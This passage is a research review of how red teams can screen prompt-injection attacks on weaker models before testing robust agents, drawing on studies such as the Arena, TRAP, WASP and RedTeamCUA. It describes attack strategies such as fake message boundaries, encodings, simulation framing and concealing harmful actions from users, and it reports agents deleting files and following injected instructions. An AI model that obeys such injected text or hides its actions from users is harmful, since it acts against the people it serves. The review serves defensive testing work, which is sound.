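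Part of this overlap comes from whether an attack used a button or a link, rather than from its wording. Of the 80 attacks that broke GPT-5, 77 used a button, as did 191 of the 273 that broke DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues alternated the two forms between tasks, so about half of the 630 attacks should have used each. If the two models had nothing in common except being more vulnerable to buttons, about 47 attacks would have worked on both. That accounts for roughly a third of the extra overlap. A tester could learn that buttons work better from a small pilot, without screening every attack.

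### Why the Arena's matrix does not measure a screen

In the Arena, each row of the matrix contains attacks that people wrote for one particular model. Attackers had no reason to keep improving a text once it worked, and Opus took more work to break than Qwen. The rows therefore differ in the effort and skill behind the attacks, as well as in which model they broke.

The Arena's gap is wider than unequal success rates alone would produce. Across the whole pool, 53% of reruns worked on Qwen and 2.5% on Opus. Attacks that first broke Opus worked on the other models, including Qwen, 44–81% of the time. By Bayes' rule, 6 to 11 of the 276 attacks that first broke Qwen (2.1–3.8%) should then have worked on Opus, but at most one did. The most likely reason for the extra gap is the way the organisers collected the attacks.

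The 0% figure is still useful to a tester who plans to develop attacks on Qwen and then send the finished ones to Opus. It does not apply to a tester who screens an existing mixed pool on Qwen, because that pool may include attacks written for tougher models, and many of those would pass the screen.

About 1,420 of the 2,679 attacks would pass a screen on Qwen. If those included 44–81% of the roughly 67 attacks that worked on Opus, then roughly 2.1–3.8% of the attacks that passed would work on Opus, compared with 2.5% of the whole pool. The screen would cut the number of runs on Opus by nearly half, but it would barely improve the hit rate and might even lower it. It could do better on an unfiltered pool, where it would also remove attacks that don't work on any model.

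The organisers ran the whole pool on both models, so they could replace this estimate with a measured figure. They would only need to regroup the attacks by whether each one worked on Qwen in the rerun, instead of by the model it first worked on.

The Arena's transfer rates are also lower because, in most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user. During the competition, Opus hid the action in only about 24% of the cases where it carried it out, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Qwen's attacks may therefore have hijacked Opus without being counted.

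### Why an earlier competition reported high transfer

Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena, ran a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tried them across models, which cost about $1,000 in model use. They stress that the attacks transferred well, and warn that "underlying shared vulnerabilities" could make different AI systems fail together. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou (2025) gives a transfer rate of 15–50%, depending on the model.

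In both competitions, attacks that succeeded on robust models also worked well on weaker ones. The 2025 organisers put more emphasis on how well attacks transferred overall, and several differences between the competitions could have increased that transfer.

- **The models were easier to break.** In 2025, participants found at least one working attack on every model for every harmful behaviour. In the Arena, Opus 4.5 held out in most scenarios, so the 2025 competition may have had no target as hard.
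- **The organisers filtered the attacks.** They used a stricter judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each pair of model and behaviour. This probably removed many weak attacks that would have failed on a rerun.
- **Many attacks were conversations.** The 2025 pool included direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent over several turns. The organisers replayed each conversation up to the last user message, including the original model's earlier replies. A target could therefore start from a transcript in which another model had already begun to cooperate.

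Attackers can also raise transfer rates by reusing their own successful attacks. When an attack works on one model, the attacker will often try the same text on another. If it works again, a copy can enter the pool for each model, and each copy is likely to succeed when the organisers rerun it on the other model. If it fails, no second copy enters the pool. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated their transfer rates. They removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, and about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity.

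### Do attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses?

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies. A lopsided matrix can't confirm this explanation, because unequal success rates would make it lopsided anyway.

A better comparison keeps the target model fixed and changes the source model. In TRAP, 79% of the attacks that had broken GPT-5 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 72% of those that had broken Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67% for GPT-OSS-120B and 54% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini's base rate is the same in all four comparisons, so it can't explain the differences. Attacks that break a more resistant model seem more likely to work on other models.

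Attacks that break the most robust model could also work on other models without exploiting a deeper weakness. Suppose that every attack has an overall strength, and that each model fails against attacks above a certain strength. Attacks that break the most robust model will then be stronger on average and will usually break the others too, even if they all exploit the same flaw. The strength may not come from the attack's text, since buttons and easy tasks also help attacks succeed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take attacks found on robust and vulnerable models, test them in new scenarios, and compare those with similar overall success rates.

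The Arena offers some evidence that models share a weakness. Its organisers found 63 almost identical attacks that presented the agent's task as a simulation and together covered 21 scenarios and nine models from several companies. But this doesn't show that only attacks on the most robust models exploit that weakness.

TRAP, by contrast, suggests that attacks may not transfer between models, because the models it tested had different weaknesses. GPT-5 was most often swayed by appeals to what other people do and to consistency with earlier behaviour, while DeepSeek-R1 was swayed by appeals to authority.

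A study of Google's open Gemma models also fits poorly with the idea that breaking a tougher model produces attacks that generalise better. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes chat attacks evolved against one generation of Gemma and replayed on three others. On Gemma 4, 2.4% of the attacks evolved against Gemma 3, by far the most vulnerable generation, worked. Attacks from the tougher generations did not do noticeably better, with success rates between 1.4% and 2.8%. But with rates this low, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

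Other researchers have drawn the same conclusion as Dziemian and colleagues from attacks that transferred better in one direction than the other. *SEAL* (2026) tests attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. Attacks developed on Qwen models transferred well to Llama models, but less well in the other direction. *SEAL* suggests that attacks developed on "more constrained" models generalise better, but it also reports that the Llama models were easier to attack in general, which could produce the same pattern. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in chat tests and recommends larger open models for developing attacks. That may be good advice for writing new attacks, but the asymmetry does not show how well a small model would screen existing ones.

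### Results from newer models

Gray Swan has rerun the Arena several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A brief search found no transfer matrix from the later rounds, but other tests include 2026 models.

The broadest study is Uchibeke's. His company, APort Technologies, makes a system that checks an agent's payments before they go through. Between March and August 2026, it ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. People had written 2,809 attacks for the three levels where the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients. Without the payment check, 73 of these attacks made at least one model pay an unapproved recipient, and only one worked on as many as five models.

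Transfer was poor in absolute terms, but the base rate was also tiny, with at most 140 successes among the 39,326 pairs of attack and model (0.36%). The 73 successful attacks therefore broke fewer than two models each on average, so an attack that worked on one model had at most about a 7% chance of working on any particular other one. That could still be up to 20 times the base rate, so even here, success on one model may be a useful signal. The evidence is thin, because two of the 790 sessions produced half of the successes.

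Measured transfer rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In one level of the same dataset, 63% of the 1,293 attacks led all 14 models to request a payment to the approved recipient, which the rules allowed. A tester who counted every payment request as a success would report high transfer. In the Gemma study, replayed attacks avoided a refusal in 14–52% of cases but produced harmful content in only 1.4–7.9%. An earlier version of that paper reported the higher figures as its transfer rates.

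Some types of attack barely transfer to stronger models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests strings of characters that a search algorithm tuned on the small model Qwen3-4B. These strings worked 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other attacks transfer very well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) covers attacks hidden in "skills", files that tell an agent how to do a job. Those that passed a screen on one model worked on others 79–97% of the time. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes 100 fixed injections from an attacker model trained against GPT-OSS-20B. At a medium reasoning setting, the injections succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B and 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These results show that attacks from small models don't always fail on larger ones, although none of the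 targets is known to be as robust as Opus was in the Arena.

The range may exist because character strings exploit quirks of a particular model, while ordinary-looking instructions exploit habits that many models share. *NameTrap* (2026), which tests whether misleading variable names can lead coding agents to write insecure code, fits this explanation. It used ten models both to create the names and to complete the code, in three coding agents. In 171 of 261 pairs of different models, names created with one model led the other to write insecure code at least once.

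In 68 of those pairs, the attack worked better on the other model than on the one used to create it. Names created with Qwen-3.5-4B succeeded 20% of the time on that model, but every time on a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. A screen on the small model with a pass mark of 50% would probably have rejected them.

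## Which attacks fail on a weak model but work on a strong one?

Attacks that fail on a weak model but work on a strong one are mostly those that require some skill from the agent. A weak agent may try to follow an injected instruction but fail to carry it out, or it may be unable to read the instruction. The screen records a failure in both cases and rejects an attack that could work on the target. "Weak" here means bad at tasks, whereas in the transfer results above it meant easy to attack.

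### Agents that obey but cannot finish

Llama 4 Maverick is not robust, even though its attack success rate in TRAP was the second lowest of the six models, at 17%, after GPT-5's. It completed only 4 of the 18 ordinary tasks (22%). When Korgul and colleagues reworded the attacks on two tasks to mention what the user had asked for, the number that succeeded against Maverick rose from 2 of 70 to 16 of 70. The number that succeeded against GPT-5 rose from 1 to 2, and only DeepSeek-R1 had more reworded attacks succeed against it than Maverick did.

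Screening attacks on Maverick would have discarded 21 of the 80 that work on GPT-5 (26%). Screening on Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have discarded only 8, although it lets through only slightly more attacks overall (128, compared with 104 for Maverick). The difference is probably because Maverick is less capable, but the success rates can't confirm this, because an attack counts as a failure whether the agent never reached the injected text or read it and ignored it.

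Testers can see the problem more directly if they score the start of an attack separately from its completion. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) did this for web agents working on copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could only post text where any user could, and wanted the agent to delete a project or change the account's email address, for example. A program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had started to pursue it. The counts below are converted from the published percentages.

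| Agent | Attacks begun (of 84) | Attacks completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard browser harness | 29 | 2 | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling harness | 45 | 0 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, desktop harness | 45 | 3 | 61% |
| o1, tool-calling harness | 72 | 14 | 70% |

These models are now old, but the pattern matters for any screen. Suppose a tester ran the 84 attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the tool-calling harness, the software that connects the model to the browser, and tried only the completed attacks on a stronger model. The tester would reject all 84, including the 14 that o1 completed. The harness also affects the results. GPT-4o-mini began more attacks in the tool-calling harness than in the standard one, but it completed much less of either the attackers' or the users' tasks there.

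Evtimov and colleagues also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for 21 attacks. In nearly half of them, its first action after reading the injection helped the attacker. It then sometimes returned to the user's task, and often clicked on irrelevant things even while its written reasoning still followed the attacker's goal. They call this "security through incompetence".

An agent's incompetence protects against some attacks more than others. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports 864 tests on agents that operate a whole desktop computer. When the injection was in a forum post and the goal was to steal files, GPT-4o tried in 88% of tests, but neither it nor any other agent succeeded. When the goal was to tamper with or delete files, which often takes a single command, GPT-4o tried in 95% of tests and succeeded in 90%. A screen that requires completion would therefore keep the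 deletion attacks but discard every file theft, so testers would never learn whether a stronger agent could complete the thefts.

### Attacks that a weak model cannot read

Some attackers encode a request so that the model can understand it but its safety training doesn't apply. The studies below tested models in chat, and the early ones are now out of date. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, from February 2024, GPT-4o was the only one of four models to consistently decode layered encodings, and it was probably the largest. The smaller models usually failed to recover the text.

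*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) shows that an attack can look weaker than it is when the model doesn't understand the request. Requests that told the model to answer in a simple code succeeded almost twice as often as plain ones when the model had understood the question, but there was no notable difference over all attempts. For example, if a plain attack works 30% of the time and an encoded one works 60% of the time when the model can follow it, both will succeed 30% of the time against a model that can follow half of the encoded requests. Against a model that can follow none of them, the encoded attack will always fail.

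Making an encoding more complex helps the attacker only up to a point. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that success rates fell once the encoding passed a certain complexity, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recover only about half of the attacks at one of the harder settings. That limit rises as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) audited transcripts from three Claude models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not.

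Haiku would therefore be a poor screen for those encodings if Opus were the target. But the audit used science questions, so it shows that Opus can read such text, not that an Opus agent would obey it. The same reasoning should apply to attacks that first teach the model an invented language, although a brief search found no test of such attacks on both weak and strong agents.

Testers can easily check for this problem before the screen starts by giving the screening model a harmless passage in the same encoding and asking for the plain text. If the model fails, its results on attacks of that type are uninformative, and those attacks should skip the screen.

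### How can testers tell refusal from inability?

They can score three things separately: whether the agent read the injection, whether it began the attacker's action, and whether it completed it. The ASR is the product of the three:

P(success) = P(reads) × P(begins, if it reads) × P(completes, if it begins).

Suppose a weak agent reads 90% of injections, starts the injected task in 60% of those it reads, and completes 10% of the tasks it starts. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 5.4%. A strong agent that reads every injection, starts 10% of the tasks and completes 95% of those has an ASR of 9.5%. The weak agent is six times as likely to start an injected task it has read, but it would look safer to testers who have only the two ASRs.

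*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked injections through an agent system. Each injection contained a unique random code, and a logger recorded how far the code travelled. The four stages were *exposed* (the code appears in something a tool returned), *persisted* (the agent writes it to shared memory), *relayed* (a second agent reads it from there) and *executed* (it appears in an outgoing action, such as an email to the attacker). The 764 runs consisted of 428 attacks without an added defence, 80 attacks with one, and 256 clean runs for comparison.

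| Model | ASR without added defence | User's task completed | Injection persisted in the two-agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% of 60 runs | 90% | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 25% of 68 | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3% of 136 | 94% | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% of 80 | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% of 84 | 100% | 0 of 20 |

Every model was exposed to the injection in every attacked run, so the differences between models arose after exposure. In the two-agent test, the first agent summarised a poisoned web page for the second. Both Claude models left the injection out of the summary, so the second agent never saw it. When GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek or GPT-5-mini wrote the code to memory, it reached execution.

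The Claude models also completed every user task, so inability probably doesn't explain why no attacks succeeded on them. Haiku 4.5 is therefore a bad screen for a different reason than Maverick. It is competent, but it would have rejected every attack in this set, including the ones that work on GPT-4o-mini.

DeepSeek executed 25% of the injections overall, but the rate depended on where the text arrived. It executed none of the 24 that were already in its stored memory and all 8 that arrived in a tool's output. A tester who screened only memory attacks on DeepSeek would wrongly conclude that the attacks were useless.

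Tracking a code can misclassify outcomes. Wang treats an injection that persists but is never executed as a refusal, but an agent that tried to act and failed could leave the same trace. A summary could also drop the code but keep the instruction in other words, which would look like a successful defence. Each combination of model and attack route had only 8 to 36 runs, all at the setting that makes a model's output least random, so eight successes in eight runs are weaker evidence than eight successes in independent trials would be.

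A screen should log what the agent tried to do as well as where the text went. The GPT-4o judge in WASP had three labels: compromised, not compromised, and outright refusal. Its instructions put both a confused agent and one that noticed the attack and ignored it under "not compromised". A screen should label these two cases separately, because only confusion suggests that a stronger model might be compromised.

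*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) labels failed attacks in a way that is closer to what a screen needs. It tests whether attacks on web software still work when a coding agent carries out the requests, and it records whether each failed attack did so because the agent refused, cleaned the attack out of the input, or made a malformed or abandoned call. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build each lost at most 2 of 40 feasible attacks, and the differences between them came from execution failures rather than refusals. Agents this capable rarely fail to carry out attacks of this kind, but a small, cheap screening model may be much less capable.

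### What do the remedies cost?

Testers can require **a minimum score on ordinary tasks** before they accept a screening model. A 50% minimum would have excluded Maverick. It would also exclude some of the cheapest models, reducing the savings, and a short test can't reliably show whether a model meets it. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 11 of TRAP's 18 tasks (61%), but with so few tasks, its true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 80%.

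The tasks used to set a minimum score also need to be about as hard as the attacks. In the standard harness, GPT-4o-mini completed 75% of the simple user tasks in WASP, but only 11% of a more demanding set on the same two websites. It would have passed a minimum based on the simple tasks, then failed to complete nearly every attack it began. Sometimes a model fails because of the harness. Evtimov and colleagues dropped o1 from the standard harness because it didn't format its actions in a way the software could read. A run without attacks catches this kind of fault, which would otherwise look like perfect security.

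**Starting the run at the injection** removes navigation failures. All 50 attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Liao and colleagues placed it directly on the poisoned page, but only half did when it had to find the page itself. The first figure overstates how well the attacks work, because the 50 were chosen for their high success rates in that setting. Starting at the injection is also less realistic, so testers still have to check in the final stage whether the target would reach the page.

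A one-action success criterion, such as the single click in TRAP, is easier for an agent to meet. Korgul and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the attacker controls everything the agent sees after the click. It also removes the need to decide whether an agent that stopped halfway refused or got stuck. But it doesn't measure what happens after the click, so attacks that get a click and nothing more will pass the screen. A very weak agent will also still miss some attacks, since a quarter of those that worked on GPT-5 failed on Maverick under this criterion.

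**Promotion on partial success** keeps any attack that the screening model starts to carry out, even if the model doesn't finish. For the desktop version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Liao and colleagues recorded attempts in 74% of tests and completions in 31%, so this rule would send the target about 2.4 times as many attacks as a rule requiring completion. With o1 as the screening model in WASP, 72 of 84 attacks would pass, so the screen would remove only 12.

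Ranking attacks by how often the agent begins them can also favour the wrong ones. Half of the attacks in WASP tried to get the agent to follow a link and revealed the real goal only afterwards, while the other half stated the goal openly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 began 34 of the 42 link attacks but completed none. It began only 11 of the 42 open attacks but completed 3. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that this agent, which works from screenshots, may not have been able to see the whole instruction in the link. A different target might see it, so the tester should keep some attacks of both types instead of ranking them on one score.

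Partial success probably works best as a second way for an attack to pass the screen. Testers can send the target model every attack the weak agent completed and, for each type of goal, a limited number of those it began but didn't finish. That keeps multi-step thefts in the test without running every attack on the target.

### Do harmless test instructions measure insecurity?

For safety and convenience, many tests replace the harmful goal with a harmless one, such as printing a set phrase or calling a dummy tool. The objection is that such a test measures willingness to follow instructions as much as insecurity. A capable, helpful agent may carry out a request it finds in an email because the request is harmless, but refuse to send the user's files to a stranger. A weaker agent may get a better score because it misses the harmless request.

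Wang's results show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the request. GPT-4o-mini obeyed all 28 injections in the three tests where the attacker wanted information sent out, but none of the 28 that told it to raise its own access rights first. Across all five models, only 2 of 132 attacks of this second kind worked. Wang attributes this to their openly hostile wording and doesn't claim that the models resist this kind of goal in general. These attacks also took two steps, so some could have failed because the model was unable to complete them.

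A good reply to the objection is that an agent should not take orders from a stranger's email, however harmless the orders are, and one that does has already treated data as instructions. Evtimov and colleagues accept this but doubt that an agent which merely prints a phrase could be made to do real damage. Both points can be right, because a harmless instruction is a fair test of whether the agent responds to the attack's wording but doesn't reliably show whether it would carry out a harmful instruction.

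Screening with harmless goals can wrongly promote attacks that the target obeys only when the request is harmless, and wrongly reject attacks whose wording works by making one particular harmful action look justified. Testers can still use harmless goals in the first stage if they restore the real goal, inside a sealed test environment, before counting any attack as a success. They should also check that the screening model obeys the same harmless request when it comes from the user, because otherwise they can't infer anything about security from the model's failures.

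### Are more capable models more or less vulnerable?

The evidence is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between attack success rates and science scores in the Arena (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). They had only 13 models, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative (about −0.7) to modestly positive (about +0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

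Within a family, the more capable model was usually harder to attack. The attack success rate was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, and Amazon's Nova models showed the same order. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. A science test is also an odd measure of capability here, because an attack is limited by how well the agent can use its tools.

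TRAP has a better measure, the share of ordinary tasks completed. Its correlation with ASR is practically zero (−0.02) across all six models, but −0.73 without Maverick. A correlation from five models is weak evidence, especially when the excluded model is the one that didn't fit the trend. Still, the difference shows how a single agent that is too weak to attack can hide a trend among the rest.

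In WASP, by contrast, o1 was among the most capable agents and by far the most vulnerable. Liao and colleagues later tested several generations of Claude on the same 50 desktop attacks. They started each agent at the beginning of the task and sorted the outcomes by hand.

| Agent | Could not reach the injection or finish the attack | Ignored the injection | Detected it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
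| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate for different reasons. Attacks on Sonnet 3.7 failed mostly because the model got lost or stuck, while Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in its reasoning and carried on with the user's task. Opus 4.5, which falls between them, could finish nearly everything but seldom noticed that anything was wrong. For these attacks at least, vulnerability rose as models became more skilled, then fell as they got better at detecting attacks.

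Opus 4.5's 83% ASR here is consistent with its robustness in the Arena, because Liao and colleagues used attacks already known to work well, while the Arena results cover every attempt, including beginners' failures. The Arena's attacks also usually had to stay hidden from the user.

The tests also differ in how much skill they demand. In the Arena, the agent started with the injected text already in its context, had a single turn to act, and was asked to do something close to its current task. A weak model was unlikely to resist these attacks just through incompetence, so differences in safety training could affect the results more. In WASP and on the desktop, the agent had to complete several steps without a mistake, and less capable agents often couldn't. A weak screening model is therefore a safer choice for attacks that need one simple action than for attacks that need a long series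 of actions.

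## Which model should do the screening?

The published evidence doesn't show that any one kind of model is best for screening. It mostly shows that models in the same family are about equally robust, but equally robust models can be vulnerable to different attacks. A small model from the target's family, though the obvious choice, may therefore not be a good screen. A good screening model is vulnerable to most of the attacks that work on the target and to few of the others. Testers can only find out whether a particular model meets this standard by running a pilot set of attacks on both it and the target.

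| Screening model | What testers assume | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small model from the target's family | Similar training leaves similar weaknesses | It may be so robust that almost no attack passes |
| Open-weight model | Developers' models have weaknesses in common | Many attacks that pass may fail on every closed model |
| Older frontier model | Newer models keep some old weaknesses and gain few new ones | It can't reveal weaknesses that are new in the target |
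| Panel of several models | The models miss different attacks | Extra models add cost but little coverage if they miss the same ones |

### Is a small model from the same family the best choice?

The three Claude 4.5 models had similarly low attack success rates in the Arena (0.5–1.3%), but the reruns are better evidence of whether the same attacks work on all three. The table shows how often attacks that had first succeeded against another model also worked on Opus.

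| Attacks first broke | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143 | 10% or less |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% |

Attacks that worked on Sonnet transferred best to Opus, but Sonnet was also one of the most robust models in the competition, and attacks that worked on robust models tended to transfer well regardless of model family. Attacks that worked on Haiku, which is in the same family, transferred less well than those from Sonnet. They may still have transferred better than those from GPT-5 or Grok 4, so a family effect is possible, but it was not strong enough for most of Haiku's attacks to work on Opus.

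The opposite direction is more relevant to screening because it shows how many of Opus's attacks another model would keep. Every other model, including Qwen as well as the Claude siblings, would have kept at least 44% of them.

Models from the same family can also differ in what they tell the user. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the requirements for the model's reply always included concealing the harmful action. When Haiku carried out the action, its reply met the requirements 42% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus. If an attack must be concealed to count as a success, screening on Haiku may pass attacks that Opus would carry out but reveal.

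TRAP gives slight evidence against choosing a screening model because it shares the target's developer. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and the target, GPT-5, yet GPT-OSS-120B was a worse screen than Claude Sonnet 3.7. It let through more attacks, but fewer of the ones that worked on GPT-5.

### Does the developer matter more than the size of the model?

*PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) tested 53 injections on agents that assess loan applications. It concludes that a model's provider predicts its vulnerability better than its tier or generation does. Without an added defence, average defence success was 99.6% for five OpenAI models, 95.8% for five from Anthropic and 85.3% for six from Google.

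Taktile ran this test and also makes the defence being tested, which labels untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. The company has less to gain from the comparison of providers than from the results for its own defence.

The provider accounts for about 60% of the variance in the 16 scores. Sorting the models into three groups of the same sizes at random would account for about 13% on average. The remaining 40% is mostly variation among Google's models, which ranged from 72.7% to 94.5%. Size was a poor guide within families:

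| Smaller model | Failed to defend | Larger model | Failed to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9% |

GPT-5 Mini would be useless as a screen here because it would reject every attack, including the few that worked on GPT-5.1.

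Dziemian and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the Arena, and they cite the larger 2025 competition for the same result. Their paper is the closest thing to an academic check on PIBench, but it isn't fully independent of the model developers because it has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Both studies compare how often models fail, but a tester choosing a screening model needs to know whether the models fail on the same attacks. The two Gemini 3.1 models in the table, for example, could have failed on completely different attacks even though their failure rates were the same.

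Chat tests suggest that models with similar safety scores can still differ on many individual questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Of the 8,911 possible pairs of models, only 41 were so similar that a 40-question test could not tell them apart on any benchmark, and 24 of those came from the same developer. Yet these pairs differed on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 questions, or about 21%. Part of that difference is noise, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

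The best attack strategies in the Arena also differed by model family, although text that imitates the model's own reasoning was among the best against every family. Claude and GPT models were also relatively vulnerable to fake message boundaries, while some of the best strategies against open-weight models ranked lower overall.

That could mean each family has its own weak points, but the differences between strategies were small. Across all models, 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Attempts combined four strategies on average, so it is hard to know which one made an attempt succeed. None of these tests included current small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

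### What about open-weight and older models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that define the model, so that anyone can run it. Testers who run one themselves can keep it unchanged for years. The provider of a hosted model may change how it serves the model without changing the model's name, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, and results from an earlier pilot may then no longer apply.

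The main drawback is wasted runs on the target. The Arena's organisers released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. That is about a third of the 276 Qwen attacks in their benchmark, and there may have been more like them. These attacks could pass a Qwen screen and then fail on any closed target.

The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B also can't process images, so the organisers could test only 2,449 of the 2,679 attacks on them. A tester who used one of these models as the only screen would have to send the other 230 attacks straight to the target or leave them out.

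An older frontier model is usually skilled enough to finish an attack and is often more vulnerable than its successor. On the Arena's pool, the success rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. A screen on the older model would pass about 1,200 attacks, and about 430 attacks in the full pool work on the newer one. At most, then, 36% of the attacks that passed the screen would work on Gemini 3 Pro. The share would be lower if some of the 430 failed on the older model, and the success rates alone aren't enough to work out how many would.

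An older model can still screen well. In TRAP, the best screen for GPT-5 was Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model from a different developer. But an older frontier model may save little money unless its price has fallen, so using one makes most sense when testers already have its results from an earlier round.

### How can testers tell whether one model can stand in for another?

Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical methods developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. For red-teaming, the models are the people and the attacks are the questions. In the two-parameter version, the chance that an attack breaks a model is

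P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*v* − *b*))).

Here *v* is the model's vulnerability and *b* is the attack's difficulty. When *v* equals *b*, the attack has a 50% chance of working. The attack's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply its success rate changes with the model's vulnerability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, uses the same formula with resistance in place of vulnerability.

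If every attack has the same *a*, the order of the attacks is the same on every model. A tester could then rank them all on one cheap model and start at the top of the list. If *a* varies, the order can reverse, even though a single number still describes each model's vulnerability:

| Attack | *a* | *b* | Chance on cheap model (*v* = 1) | Chance on target (*v* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 82% | 1% |
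| B | 0.5 | 2 | 38% | 18% |

A screen with a pass mark of 50% would promote A and reject B, although B is far more likely to break the target. Testers can't detect this with one cheap model, because it gives only one success rate for each attack and they need to estimate both *a* and *b*. Two or more screening models that differ in vulnerability can show how quickly an attack's success rate falls as models get more robust, but predicting results on a target more robust than any of them is still an extrapolation.

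In practice *a* varies a lot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences between questions in every benchmark they studied. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also rejected the equal-*a* version for its six benchmarks. Those are mostly chat benchmarks, but there is no obvious reason why injections would vary less.

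Screening can also fail if the cheap model and the target come from families with different weaknesses. Suppose we score each model's vulnerability to fake message markers and to appeals to authority. The target scores 1 on markers and −1 on authority, and the cheap model has the opposite scores. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, an attack that uses only markers works 88% of the time on the target and 12% on the cheap model. For an attack that uses only authority, these rates are reversed. If the pool contains equal numbers of both, attacks have the same overall success rate on the two models, yet screening on the cheap one would discard most of the attacks that work on the target.

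### Does one dimension fit real data?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors in models' estimated scores on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". This doesn't show how many factors a set of injections would need, because the benchmarks measure very different things, including whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

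Even a single benchmark can measure more than one ability. Ai2, a research institute, found that harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark were more closely associated with safety, and harmless ones with general reasoning. An agent test that combines resisting attacks with completing ordinary tasks could have the same problem.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one dimension to each of their six benchmarks, and the ranking of models it produced almost exactly matched the ranking by raw score (a correlation of at least 0.97). This is weak evidence for a single dimension, because both rankings come from the same answers and would probably agree closely even if the models had several kinds of weakness. Screening also depends on how the attacks rank, which this comparison doesn't test.

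The large reductions in testing in this research have the same limitation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score on some benchmarks with about ten well-chosen questions, 97–99% fewer than the full set. The best questions for estimating a score are those the model has about a 50% chance of passing, because their outcomes are hardest to predict. A red team looking for attacks that break the target can't use this method to skip most of its pool.

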